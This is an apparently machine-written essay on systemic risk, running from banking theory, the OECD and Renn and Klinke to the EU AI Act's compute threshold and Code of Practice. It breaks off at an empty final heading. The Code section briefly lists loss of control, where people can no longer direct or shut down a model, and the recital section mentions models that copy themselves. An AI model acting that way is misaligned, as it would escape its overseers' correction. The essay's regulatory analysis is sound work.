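# Renn and Klinke's Concept of Systemic Risk and the EU AI Act

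## Systemic risk in finance and in the OECD report of 2003

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, not only one of its parts. In the early 2000s the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, widened the term to include epidemics, floods and terrorism. The European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has since given it another meaning. The Act places extra duties on developers of some general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different products, because it attributes "systemic risk" to those models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term from banking law to the Act. The Act defines it by a model's capabilities, its effects on the market and the spread of harm to those who build on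 it. We need to know the older meanings to judge whether the Act kept more than the name.

Both build on an ordinary idea of risk. In *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) the OECD describes risk as a combination of two factors, the probability that a harmful event will occur and the damage it would cause. Insurers and engineers commonly multiply the two:

expected damage = probability × extent of damage

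If a thousand houses each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year, the expected damage is one house a year, and the actual number will rarely exceed three. If the houses stand so close together that either all of them burn or none does, again with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected damage is still one house a year, but a fire would destroy the whole town and probably bankrupt its insurer. The financial concept of systemic risk is about this difference between separate and simultaneous losses, which the formula for expected damage does not capture.

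### The financial sense

In *What Is Systemic Risk*, the economist Kaufman and the law professor Scott (2003) define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns of single parts. They recognise it by the joint movement of most or all of the parts. In banking, this means that failures cluster within one country or across several.

The usual example is a bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years at a time but promises depositors their money on demand. If many of them ask at once, the bank must sell its loans quickly and at a loss, and it may run out of money even if it could have paid everyone over time. The problem becomes systemic when other banks fail too, and Kaufman and Scott found three accounts in the literature of how that might happen.

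In a macroshock, a large event such as a collapse in asset prices hits most of the economy at nearly the same time. In a chain reaction, one bank's failure to pay its debts causes other banks to fail. Suppose Bank A defaults on a loan of 10 million from Bank B, and B has only 6 million of capital to absorb losses. B is now insolvent and may default on what it owes to Bank C. The chain stops at the first bank whose capital exceeds the loss that reaches it, so chains tend to be longer when banks have little capital. A common shock can spread even between banks that owe each other nothing. Depositors see one bank fail on its farm loans, for example, and wonder which others hold similar loans. Until they find out, many of them move their money somewhere safer, and sound banks lose deposits along with unsound ones.

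Kaufman and Scott concluded that this happens less often than people fear, at least in the United States. They cite a survey of 2,955 failures of national banks between 1865 and 1936, in which runs and loss of public confidence made up less than 5 percent of the causes listed. When Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The federal deposit insurer protected all of them. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, only twenty-seven banks would have become insolvent even at a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss.

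Hacker and colleagues present the Kaufman–Scott definition as a product of research on the bank runs of the 1930s, in which local failures set off cascades. But Kaufman and Scott themselves argue that runs in that decade rarely, if ever, ruined solvent banks. Their evidence is mainly American, however, and ends before 2008. In that year, the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers persuaded officials that the global financial system might collapse (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017, *Things are different today*).

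That crisis brought the term into a general European statute on financial supervision, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system as a whole. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". In 2019 the European Union reworded the clause to mention the economy of a single member state expressly. Unlike Kaufman and Scott's definition, the legal one requires that trouble within finance also threaten harm outside it. The preamble to the 2010 regulation lists three criteria for judging which institutions matter most: their size, how easily others could replace their services, and how closely they are linked to the rest of the system.

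In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* (2010), the economist John Taylor asked whether officials could use the term "systemic risk" to decide in advance which firms were systemically important. He found it still as "vague and amorphous" as when Kaufman and Scott wrote.

### The OECD report

The OECD's project on systemic risks ran from 2000 to 2002, and its report appeared in 2003 under two titles. It is *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* on the cover and still in the OECD's catalogue, but *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century* on the title page. A reader who knows only the cover could miss that the book is about systemic risk.

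The risk researchers Ortwin Renn and Andreas Klinke contributed to the project but did not write the report. The OECD names Reza Lahidji, a member of its staff, as the principal author. Renn sat on the steering group, and the list of contributing experts includes both men, with Klinke misspelled as "Klinde". In 2001 they had written their own report for the OECD, *Systemic Risk: A New Challenge for Risk Management*. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) later summarised their account of systemic risk, which is based on complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and ripple effects. The definition in the 2003 report is shorter and of a different kind, and it is best credited to the OECD.

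According to that definition, a systemic risk is one that "affects the systems on which society depends". The OECD's examples of such systems are health, transport, the environment and telecommunications; elsewhere in the book it adds energy, food and water. It studied five clusters of risk:

- natural disasters
- technological accidents
- infectious diseases
- food safety
- terrorism

The OECD report left out systemic risks to markets, especially financial markets, though it considered some aspects of financial systems. It also left out threats to economic stability, such as inflation, and threats to political stability. It covered dangers to life and health, property, infrastructure and the environment. According to Renn and colleagues, the OECD took a concept that specialists in financial markets had developed and put it in a much wider context.

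The book mainly argues that such risks were changing and that officials who relied on past records would be unprepared. Natural disasters killed about 79,000 people a year in the 1990s and affected some 200 million. The OECD was careful with these figures because better observation accounts for part of the recorded rise in disasters, and it said that whether they were really becoming more frequent was highly controversial. It was more confident about four forces that would reshape risk in the coming decades.

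Under demography, the OECD expected three billion more people by 2050, nearly all of them in the cities of developing countries, and a larger share of old people, who are more vulnerable to epidemics. Under the environment, it listed climate change, scarce water and the loss of species. Under socioeconomic structures, it listed poverty, the shrinking role of the state and the concentration of industry. Concentration can increase risk. For example, a supertanker can spill more in one accident than any of several smaller ships, and linked information networks are more vulnerable to a computer virus if they all run the same software.

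The remaining force was technology, and the OECD singled out three aspects of it, starting with connectedness. Satellites and wireless communications help rescuers reach victims and issue warnings, but connections also give accidents, diseases and malicious acts more ways to spread. The OECD thought damage was highly unlikely to reach every part of a network, but it worried that the failure of critical nodes could do great harm downstream.

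The OECD next discussed the speed and pervasiveness of change. A firm rushing to win a market may not think through its product's effects, and the product may be in widespread use before anyone knows what they are. The OECD's example was the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 because of how programmers had long written dates. That choice had looked harmless but caused alarm many years later. The OECD added that vital systems were coming to depend on the new technologies, so methods of assessing risk would need constant revision.

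The last aspect was that some technologies might fundamentally change the landscape of risk. The OECD listed biotechnology, robotics, nanotechnology and xenotransplantation (the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people), but not artificial intelligence. It was concerned that some of these technologies alter living matter, that many can copy themselves, and that others might be cheap to use once developed. They could therefore spread easily and cause unpredictable and perhaps irreversible changes. The OECD reported that the gloomier forecasts of this kind were controversial.

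### Three cases

The OECD's definition depends on whether a danger hits something society cannot do without, while Kaufman and Scott's depends on how far failure spreads among the parts of a system, whatever the system is for. The OECD also discusses at length how failure spreads, but does not make this part of its test for calling a risk systemic. One of its examples is the French storms of 1999, after which engineers were slow to restore electricity because the transport networks had broken down as well.

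Car accidents fail both tests, because one crash does not generally cause the next and the roads stay open. The OECD uses them as an example of a risk that strikes individuals and has "only an isolated impact on society". A high death toll does not make them a systemic risk. Renn and colleagues give a figure of 22,000 fatal road accidents in Germany for 1972, nearly three times the 8,000 deaths a year that the OECD attributes to recorded technological disasters worldwide in the 1990s.

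A flood that disables all the hospitals in a region is systemic in the OECD sense, because it is a natural disaster that disrupts health care. Whether it is also systemic in the financial sense, applied to hospitals, depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the region's hospitals, the flood is systemic because every part has failed together, as in a macroshock. If the system is the national health service, only one part has failed and the others can take its patients, so the flood is not systemic unless the extra patients overwhelm the neighbouring hospitals and these fail in turn. That would be a chain reaction like the one Kaufman and Scott describe among banks.

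The results are nearly reversed for bank runs. Kaufman and Scott's central case is a run that spreads to most banks, and a run on one bank is not what they have in mind. The OECD leaves out both, but only because it limits its subject. Its definition alone would cover a general banking collapse, since a modern society depends on its payment system about as much as on its telephones.

### The criticism of 2017

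Fourteen years after the report, Renn and colleagues called its definition "little more than a preliminary hint" because it leaves open how large the possible impact must be, how many people make up a "society", and how heavily they must depend on a system before it counts. They saw no plausible way to settle these questions. In the example of the flooded hospitals, a region of ten million people with no working hospital seems a clear case of systemic risk and a valley with one closed clinic does not, but the definition gives officials no way to decide where to draw the line between them.

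They also criticize Kaufman and Scott's definition, which they find far too broad. It would cover the death of a living body, since a body is a system and most of its parts fail together when it dies. It would also cover the bankruptcy of a single firm and even the lighting of a match. A single bank is a system too, so its failure would count as systemic, although economists introduced the term precisely to distinguish the failure of one bank from the failure of banking as a whole.

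Renn and colleagues replace both with a concept based on examples: the financial crisis, climate change, and international tensions that could lead to a third world war. They argue that such risks are global, have tangled causes, and are non-linear and stochastic. Non-linear means that a small push can have a very large effect once a system has reached a tipping point, often one that nobody knew of beforehand. Stochastic means that chance partly determines which of several futures comes about. In their account of how such risks arise, very many small actions, such as individual loans and withdrawals, produce a stable large-scale pattern, which in turn influences the actions. Slow changes from outside, such as rising private debt, can bring the system to a point where it may develop in several ways. On this view, people face a systemic risk if they expect some of the possible futures at that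 point to be catastrophic. A future is catastrophic for someone who would not accept it in exchange for any amount of some other good, as some people would not give up coral reefs for any gain in economic growth.

This concept excludes the match and the single bank, whose failure Renn and colleagues class with house fires as a conventional risk that insurance and safety rules can handle. But it also excludes much of what the OECD had studied. A regional flood is not global, and Renn and colleagues list floods due to natural climate variability among the dangers that modern risk management has made less severe. The new concept also does not give officials a sharper line to apply. Renn and colleagues acknowledge that people differ over which futures they would refuse whatever the benefits, so two well-informed people can disagree about whether the same danger is systemic.

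## Renn and Klinke's four properties and what they require of regulators

The OECD's definition left officials to work out how much harm makes a risk systemic. Klinke and Renn instead asked why experts and officials find some risks so hard to handle. Their 2006 article gives systemic risks four properties: complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and ripple effects. The first three concern what people know about a risk and how they judge it, while the fourth concerns where the harm spreads.

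### The four properties

Complexity is the difficulty of identifying and measuring the causal links between many possible causes and a specific harm. According to Klinke and Renn, this is difficult because causes may strengthen or weaken one another, effects may feed back on their causes, harm may appear only after a long delay, and individuals may react differently to the same exposure. An illness with only three suspected chemical causes may therefore be complex if the chemicals act together and take twenty years to cause harm. A mechanical watch has hundreds of parts but is not complex in this sense, because a watchmaker can find the one that stopped it.

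Uncertainty is whatever lowers confidence in an estimated chain of cause and effect. Klinke and Renn include statistical variation, measurement errors, ignorance and indeterminacy. Complexity that scientists cannot resolve adds to uncertainty, but a simple relationship can be uncertain too, either because nobody has studied it or because the outcome depends on chance.

Ambiguity means that the same data can have several legitimate interpretations. People may disagree about what the facts mean, or about which values to apply to them. Klinke and Renn's example is pesticide residues in food. Most analysts agree that the risk to health is extremely low, yet many people demand strict regulation.

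Renn (2016), in *Systemic Risks*, gives German figures that help distinguish uncertainty from ambiguity. Of every 100,000 Germans, about 26,000 die of cancer. General medical opinion attributes only 26 cases to pesticide residues and chemical preservatives in food, with a range of roughly 0 to 120, while some environmental organisations put the number as high as 240. The gap between 26 and 240 is uncertainty, which better studies could narrow. More measurement will not remove ambiguity, as when two people accept the figure of 26 but disagree about whether food producers may impose that risk on people who did not choose it.

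Ripple effects are secondary and further consequences outside the place or domain where the harm began. Klinke and Renn add that these effects cross borders, so national regulation alone cannot deal with them. In 2016, Renn gave the example of BSE, or "mad cow disease", which the 2006 article had mentioned only as a recent scandal. The disease harmed British farming, and then the animal feed industry, the national economy, public health procedures and politics.

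Renn was too dismissive in writing that people refused to eat British beef despite evidence that it posed little danger to them. The human form of mad cow disease killed more than 170 people in Britain, and in the early years nobody knew how many would die. The example still holds, because farmers and feed makers lost money whether or not the fear was justified.

The idea of ripples comes from an earlier theory, which Renn helped to develop, of how social reactions amplify risks. According to *The social amplification of risk framework*, a later review of that theory, ripples travel through human connections as people talk about a hazard, form a view of it and change their behaviour. This explains how a cattle disease could damage businesses that had no sick cattle.

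Renn told the magazine StrategicRISK that systemic risks combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity. None of these alone is enough to make a risk systemic, since Klinke and Renn acknowledge that even some simple and almost certain risks cause controversy. Whether a risk is systemic therefore depends largely on its ripple effects.

### Criteria, classes and responses

Klinke and Renn argue that regulators need to know more about a systemic risk than its probability and the extent of damage. They took a longer list of criteria from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which had surveyed experts for its annual report of 1998. The Council's additions were:

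- incertitude, an overall measure of the different kinds of uncertainty
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long it lasts
- reversibility, or whether people can restore the earlier state, for example by replanting a forest
- delay, the time between the triggering event and the damage
- violation of equity, the gap between those who benefit and those who bear the risk
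- potential of mobilisation, or how far the risk offends people's interests and values and so causes conflict and distress

The Center of Technology Assessment in Stuttgart, where Klinke directed risk research, later split mobilisation into four parts: injustice, psychological stress, potential for conflict, and spill-over effects. A spill-over occurs, for example, when a highly symbolic loss unsettles financial markets or discredits the authorities. Harm that moves from one domain to another therefore counts only as one part of mobilisation.

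Klinke and Renn doubted that officials would have time to apply so many criteria, so they adopted a "traffic light" with three areas. Risks in the normal area are well understood, limited and reversible, and probability times damage describes them adequately. In the intermediate and intolerable areas, assessments are less reliable and the damage may be global or irreversible. Klinke and Renn describe these two areas together and set no threshold between them. They want regulators to move risks into the normal area, where routine management is enough, but not necessarily to eliminate them.

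To make the scheme usable, the Council grouped risks with similar extreme qualities into six classes named after figures in Greek mythology. It left out small accidents, such as car crashes, that together claim many victims. Klinke and Renn matched each class to a response.

| Class | Main features | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very low probability, very large damage | Nuclear energy, large chemical plants, dams | Science-based |
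| Cyclops | Large damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, floods, AIDS | Science-based, with some precaution |
| Pythia | Probability and damage both uncertain | Instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet, some genetic engineering in farming | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible change, often discovered late | Some human interventions in the environment | Precautionary |
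| Cassandra | High probability and damage, long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of biological diversity | Discursive |
| Medusa | Little harm according to most experts, but great public fear | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

A regulator has to decide which aspect of a hazard is of concern before using this table to classify it. Climate change belongs to Cassandra if the concern is gradual warming, which scientists understand fairly well, and to Pythia if the concern is a sudden, self-reinforcing change.

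The responses differ mainly in who takes part. The response to complexity is science-based, and its participants are experts, who need not be scientists. They argue about the facts until they agree on a description of the risk or at least clarify where they differ. For a dam, they might discuss how likely it is to fail and how far the water would reach.

A precautionary response addresses uncertainty. Experts still collect the evidence, but stakeholders and public interest groups join them, because science cannot determine how much uncertainty a society should accept for a possible benefit. Caution may prevent irreversible harm, but too much of it deprives people of a useful crop or medicine.

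A discursive response addresses ambiguity by involving the people affected, through legal procedures, mediation or direct citizen participation. They discuss fairness, the kind of life they want and how much weight each criterion deserves. Residents who oppose a radio mast, for example, may care more about having had no say in its location than about the measured radiation.

This scheme fits systemic risks imperfectly. If systemic risks combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, as Renn told the magazine, a regulator would need all three responses, yet the article assigns most classes to only one. The scheme also has no separate response to ripple effects, and Klinke and Renn write only that these require interdisciplinary mechanisms in international governance. The fit is probably imperfect because the scheme is older than its use for systemic risks. The Council devised its criteria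 for global environmental risks, and Klinke and Renn (1999) proposed a separate kind of management for ambiguity before the OECD's project began.

### The later lists

By 2016 Renn had a different list, which described systemic risks as global, highly interconnected, nonlinear and stochastic. He and his colleagues used it again in 2017. He still described ripple effects as a main feature of these risks. He no longer listed ambiguity as a property, but still treated it as a problem for those who govern such risks. The new list describes the system itself more than what people know about it.

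A simple calculation, which is not Renn's, shows what nonlinearity can mean for a regulator. Suppose that each failure in a network causes *k* further failures on average. One initial failure then causes *k* others, these cause *k*² more, and so on. As long as *k* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

That makes 2 failures at *k* = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At *k* = 1 the sum has no finite limit, and only the size of the network or outside intervention bounds the damage. Raising *k* by 0.09 adds less than half a failure when *k* starts at 0.5, but 90 failures when it starts at 0.9.

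Chance makes the danger harder to see. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for independent rare events, then even at *k* = 0.99 more than a third of initial failures cause no others. An official who has seen several failures that didn't spread might conclude that the network is safe. Renn and colleagues similarly argue that unknown tipping points encourage people to repeat their errors until it is too late.

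In *Systemic Risks*, Lucas, Renn and Jaeger (2018) looked for the mathematics of such behaviour in physics and chemistry. A laser, for example, has a tipping point too, an energy threshold above which a single light wave replaces the usual mixture.

Another of their examples is the logistic map, a rule that calculates each value of *x* from the one before:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ (1 − *x*ₙ)

Here *x* might stand for the size of an animal population as a share of some maximum, and *r* for its growth rate. Under the same rule, the population settles at about 0.64 when *r* is 2.8, alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80 when *r* is 3.2, and fluctuates without any regular pattern when *r* is 3.9. At 3.9, a tiny difference in the starting value soon leads to a completely different course.

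Lucas and colleagues give a more practical example, a model of Italy's high-voltage electricity network in which every component fails above a certain load. When one fails, the others must carry more, which may cause them to fail too. As the total load on the grid rises, a cascade of failures becomes more likely, and the blackout tends to come suddenly.

Lucas and colleagues claim there is overwhelming empirical evidence that similar patterns occur in markets, epidemics and revolutions, but they mostly offer analogies. They also acknowledge that no rigorous theory exists for how people act in such models. A regulator can therefore use the models to explore what might happen under different assumptions, but not to predict what will happen. Lucas and colleagues suggest warning signs, such as private debt relative to the size of the economy, but do not say what level should cause alarm.

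Renn (2021) changed the list again in *New challenges for risk analysis*. He names complexity, effects across borders, stochastic relationships, and nonlinearity with tipping points, and adds that systemic risks often receive less public attention than they deserve. BSE was an exception, since it received a great deal of attention.

*Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives*, by Renn and six co-authors, appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2022. Renn's institute, the Research Institute for Sustainability, announced the paper in *New Solutions for Addressing Systemic Risks* (2020), which characterises systemic risks by high complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity and effects beyond the system where they originate. This list is almost exactly the same as the 2006 one. The 2016 list differs, so anyone who applies "Renn's concept" to a new danger has to specify which version they mean. A danger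 whose causes are clear but whose acceptability people dispute has one of the properties listed in 2006 and 2022, and may have none of those listed in 2016.

### The International Risk Governance Council

The concept reached officials and companies largely through the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body founded in Geneva that advises on handling risks. In 2005, the IRGC set out its general framework in the *White Paper on Risk Governance*, which Renn wrote. Risk governance is the process by which public bodies, firms, experts and citizens assess a risk and decide what to do about it. The white paper recommends that authorities assess people's concerns as well as the physical danger. For a radio mast, they would study people's fear of it as well as its radiation.

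In his 2016 account of the framework, Renn matched complexity with a probability-based strategy, uncertainty with a resilience-based one, and ambiguity with a discourse-based one. The emphasis on resilience matters because a precautionary regulator may restrict an activity until more is known about it, whereas one relying on resilience may allow it and prepare people to cope if it goes wrong.

IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* (2010) turned to the causes of new risks and identified twelve contributing factors. Cleeland, in *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks*, sorts them into three levels:

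- **Structure:** scientific unknowns, loss of safety margins, positive feedback, and varying susceptibilities to risk
- **Society:** conflicts about interests, values and science; social dynamics; and technological advances
- **Decisions by individuals and institutions:** temporal complications, communication, information asymmetries, perverse incentives, and malicious motives and acts

Cleeland considers some of these relevant to every kind of risk, but considers loss of safety margins and positive feedback especially relevant to systemic risks. A system has a safety margin when it can cope with more stress than it faces. It loses that margin when its parts become so tightly connected that a failure in one affects others almost at once. Positive feedback amplifies a disturbance, as when falling share prices frighten investors into selling, which makes prices fall further.

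Cleeland's remedies include firewalls that limit the spread of damage and components that can work for a while without the others. Both reduce *k* in the calculation above. Lowering *k* from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the expected number of failures, from ten to five. But spare capacity costs money and brings no benefit until an emergency, so shareholders and taxpayers press organisations to cut it.

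IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) set out a seven-step procedure for organisations. An organisation explores the system and its boundaries, develops scenarios, decides how much risk it can tolerate, and works out strategies with others. It then deals with unexpected barriers, tests and carries out the strategies, and monitors the results. A "navigator" coordinates the work and brings the participants together.

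The guidelines also explain why organisations may neglect systemic risks even when they know about them. Everyone is responsible for some part of the system, but nobody has the authority to act on all of it. Each participant also gains in the short run by leaving others to pay for safety. A procedure that one organisation adopts voluntarily can help it survive a breakdown but does little to remove these obstacles.

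### The charge of overbreadth

Renn and colleagues criticized earlier definitions of systemic risk as too broad, and critics can say the same of Renn's own concept. They can easily point to his boldest example, a 2016 statement that a link between the 2008 financial crisis and the Ebola epidemic that struck West Africa in 2014 "cannot be ruled out".

He suggested a chain of five steps. Investors with few attractive alternatives speculated in food, which raised the world prices of rice and corn. Poor countries then had to borrow more to feed their people. Their debts forced many West African states to suspend almost all capital investment in health care and infrastructure, with devastating consequences when Ebola came.

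People can rule out very few causal links between large events, so under this standard almost anything would count as a ripple effect of almost anything else. Even if each of the five steps independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the whole chain would have only a 17 percent chance. Weak health care in the region also has other explanations. Liberia and Sierra Leone, two of the worst-affected countries, had emerged from civil wars little more than a decade earlier.

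Defining complexity as difficulty in tracing causes makes this problem worse, because an official who looks for a causal link and finds none can take the failure as a sign of complexity, and so as a reason to call the risk systemic. Renn comes close to this reasoning when he concludes from the Ebola example that systemic risks are impenetrable to lay people who think in direct causal chains.

The 2008 financial crisis was systemic whether or not it contributed to the Ebola epidemic. Losses spread from reckless institutions to fairly healthy ones, and taxpayers paid for the rescue. The ripple effects of BSE are just as easy to observe. A regulator can demand such evidence for each effect and treat the link to Ebola as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

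Applied this way, the concept excludes many risks. Renn's example of a conventional risk is a fire at a school, where sprinklers and fire drills protect the children, insurance covers much of the cost and lessons resume within days. Lucas and colleagues add that the system must provide a vital service, so the total breakdown of a car or a sewing machine does not count. They also write "transboundary" where Renn and colleagues wrote "global" a year earlier, which makes it easier to include a flood that crosses a border.

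The IRGC has used the term "systemic risk" more loosely. Its guidelines class car accidents, bicycle theft and obesity as conventional risks, but give the disruption of taxi firms by companies such as Uber as an example of systemic risk. Drivers may lose their livelihoods, and parking operators and garages may also suffer. However, passengers can still travel, so no vital service has failed. If harm to established firms and their suppliers were enough, almost every successful invention would create a systemic risk.

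Requiring a vital service excludes the taxi firms, but it also revives a question Renn and colleagues had put to the OECD about how heavily a society must depend on a system before its failure counts as systemic. Lucas and colleagues offer no measure of that dependence.

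## What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is based on a kind of product and does not mention vital services, so it avoids the problem of measuring how heavily a society depends on them. Under Article 3(65), which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must arise specifically from the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the line of firms from a model's developer to those that build products on it and those that use the products.

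The same article defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as the OECD did in 2003. Klinke and Renn considered that idea adequate only for routine risks.

### The conditions in Article 3(65)

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A risk is presumably specific to these capabilities if weaker models do not pose it to a similar degree. Fake product reviews would probably fail this test, since models from several years ago could write them well enough. Step-by-step help with making a nerve agent would pass if only the newest models could give it reliably.

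This standard moves as the technology improves. A model that led the field in 2024 may be far behind in 2026, and by then dozens of cheaper models may pose the same risks. Read strictly, the definition covers only the best model at any moment and any that equal it. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers can use to show they meet their duties, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter read the definition more loosely. Their July 2025 statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives models from three rival firms as examples: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

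A risk can affect the Union market through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model used in the software of most European banks might therefore qualify before it had harmed anyone. The European Union adopted the Act mainly under its treaty power to regulate the internal market, which is probably why even harm to health or rights has to count as an effect on the market.

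Suppose two thousand firms in a model's value chain build customer service tools on it, and the model has a flaw that lets attackers extract private data. All the tools may then have the flaw at the same time. This is more like Kaufman and Scott's macroshock than their chain reaction, because the harm reaches the firms through a shared supplier, not through one another's failures.

### How a model enters the category

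*Article 51* of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. To make the first criterion workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵.

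Engineers often estimate this total for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies. *Recital 111* of the Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data and fine-tune the model, so the first model could still exceed the threshold after further refinement.

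According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, providers should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of their model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. They may argue that their model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute.

For the second route, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII. Those listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the number of users and the tools a model can operate. The Commission considers that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

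Article 3(65) requires every systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high capability, and Article 51 also allows designation for equivalent "impact". If the Commission designated a popular but mediocre model, its provider would have to mitigate systemic risks that, by definition, the model might not have. The Commission's research centre has published an external study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025).

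The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended many parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the definition, the classification rules and the extra duties unchanged. The threshold stayed at 10²⁵, although the Act requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

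Nobody seems to have an exact count of the models above the threshold, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large models, estimated that there were more than thirty by mid-2025. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that the extra duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, while the definition still refers to the most advanced ones.

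### Duties and examples

Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models. Providers must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources
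- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission, which alone supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

The Act's examples of systemic risk are in its preamble. Holistic AI's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, false or discriminatory content, models that copy themselves, and an event that sets off "a chain reaction" affecting up to an entire city. Some of these examples fit the definition poorly. Models far behind the most advanced ones can produce discriminatory text, so a provider could argue that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A recital can guide the reading of an article but not override it,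 so such examples probably count only where greater capability makes the harm worse.

### How the Code of Practice fills the category

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the Code's release to 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter gives systemic risks three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions of Article 3(65). It then lists six contributing characteristics:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities
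- it grows with the model's reach
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions
- it is difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm

A provider considers these characteristics when deciding whether a risk is systemic, but the Code does not say how many must be present or how much each one weighs. For four "specified" risks, the Code has already decided:

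- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding weaknesses in software automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

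Every signatory must assess these four risks and look for others, starting from a broad list that includes the environment, privacy, economic security, non-discrimination and concentration of power. A risk on that list counts as systemic only if the signatory's own analysis finds that it is. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must set measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

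Academics have used the term far more broadly. In December 2024, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 86 papers, selected from 1,781 documents, in which they found 13 categories of systemic risk from AI and 50 sources of such risk. The categories included loss of control, but also environmental harm and structural discrimination, which a signatory of the Code may examine and set aside. The review was meant to record what researchers worry about, while the Code is meant to guide firms' testing. Uuk and colleagues also treated systemic risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, without the Act's requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. That requirement would probably have removed some of their categories.

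### Where the term came from

Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the Commission's first draft of April 2021 did not cover general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", but no separate class for those with systemic risk. That class emerged in the final negotiations and was part of the political agreement of December 2023.

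By then the European Union had used the term in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks". That law is an obvious candidate for the source of the AI Act's term, but Article 3(65) and Recitals 110 and 111 do not name a source or mention banking law, the OECD report or Klinke and Renn.

Palumbo's *What makes a risk “systemic”?* reports that in *Amazon v. European Commission* (2025), an EU court read systemic risks in the Digital Services Act as large-scale risks to society and rejected an analogy with finance. Judges may one day read the AI Act the same way, but the ruling does not settle what the AI Act means by systemic risk, because it concerned a different law and came after the AI Act was drafted.

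The examples in Recital 110 have a clearer origin. The recital attributes many of them to "international approaches", and much of its wording matches a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 states published in October 2023. The matching text includes the sentence about a chain reaction, which is the example most like Kaufman and Scott's chain of bank failures. That example therefore probably reached the Act through diplomacy about AI.

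### Likenesses and differences

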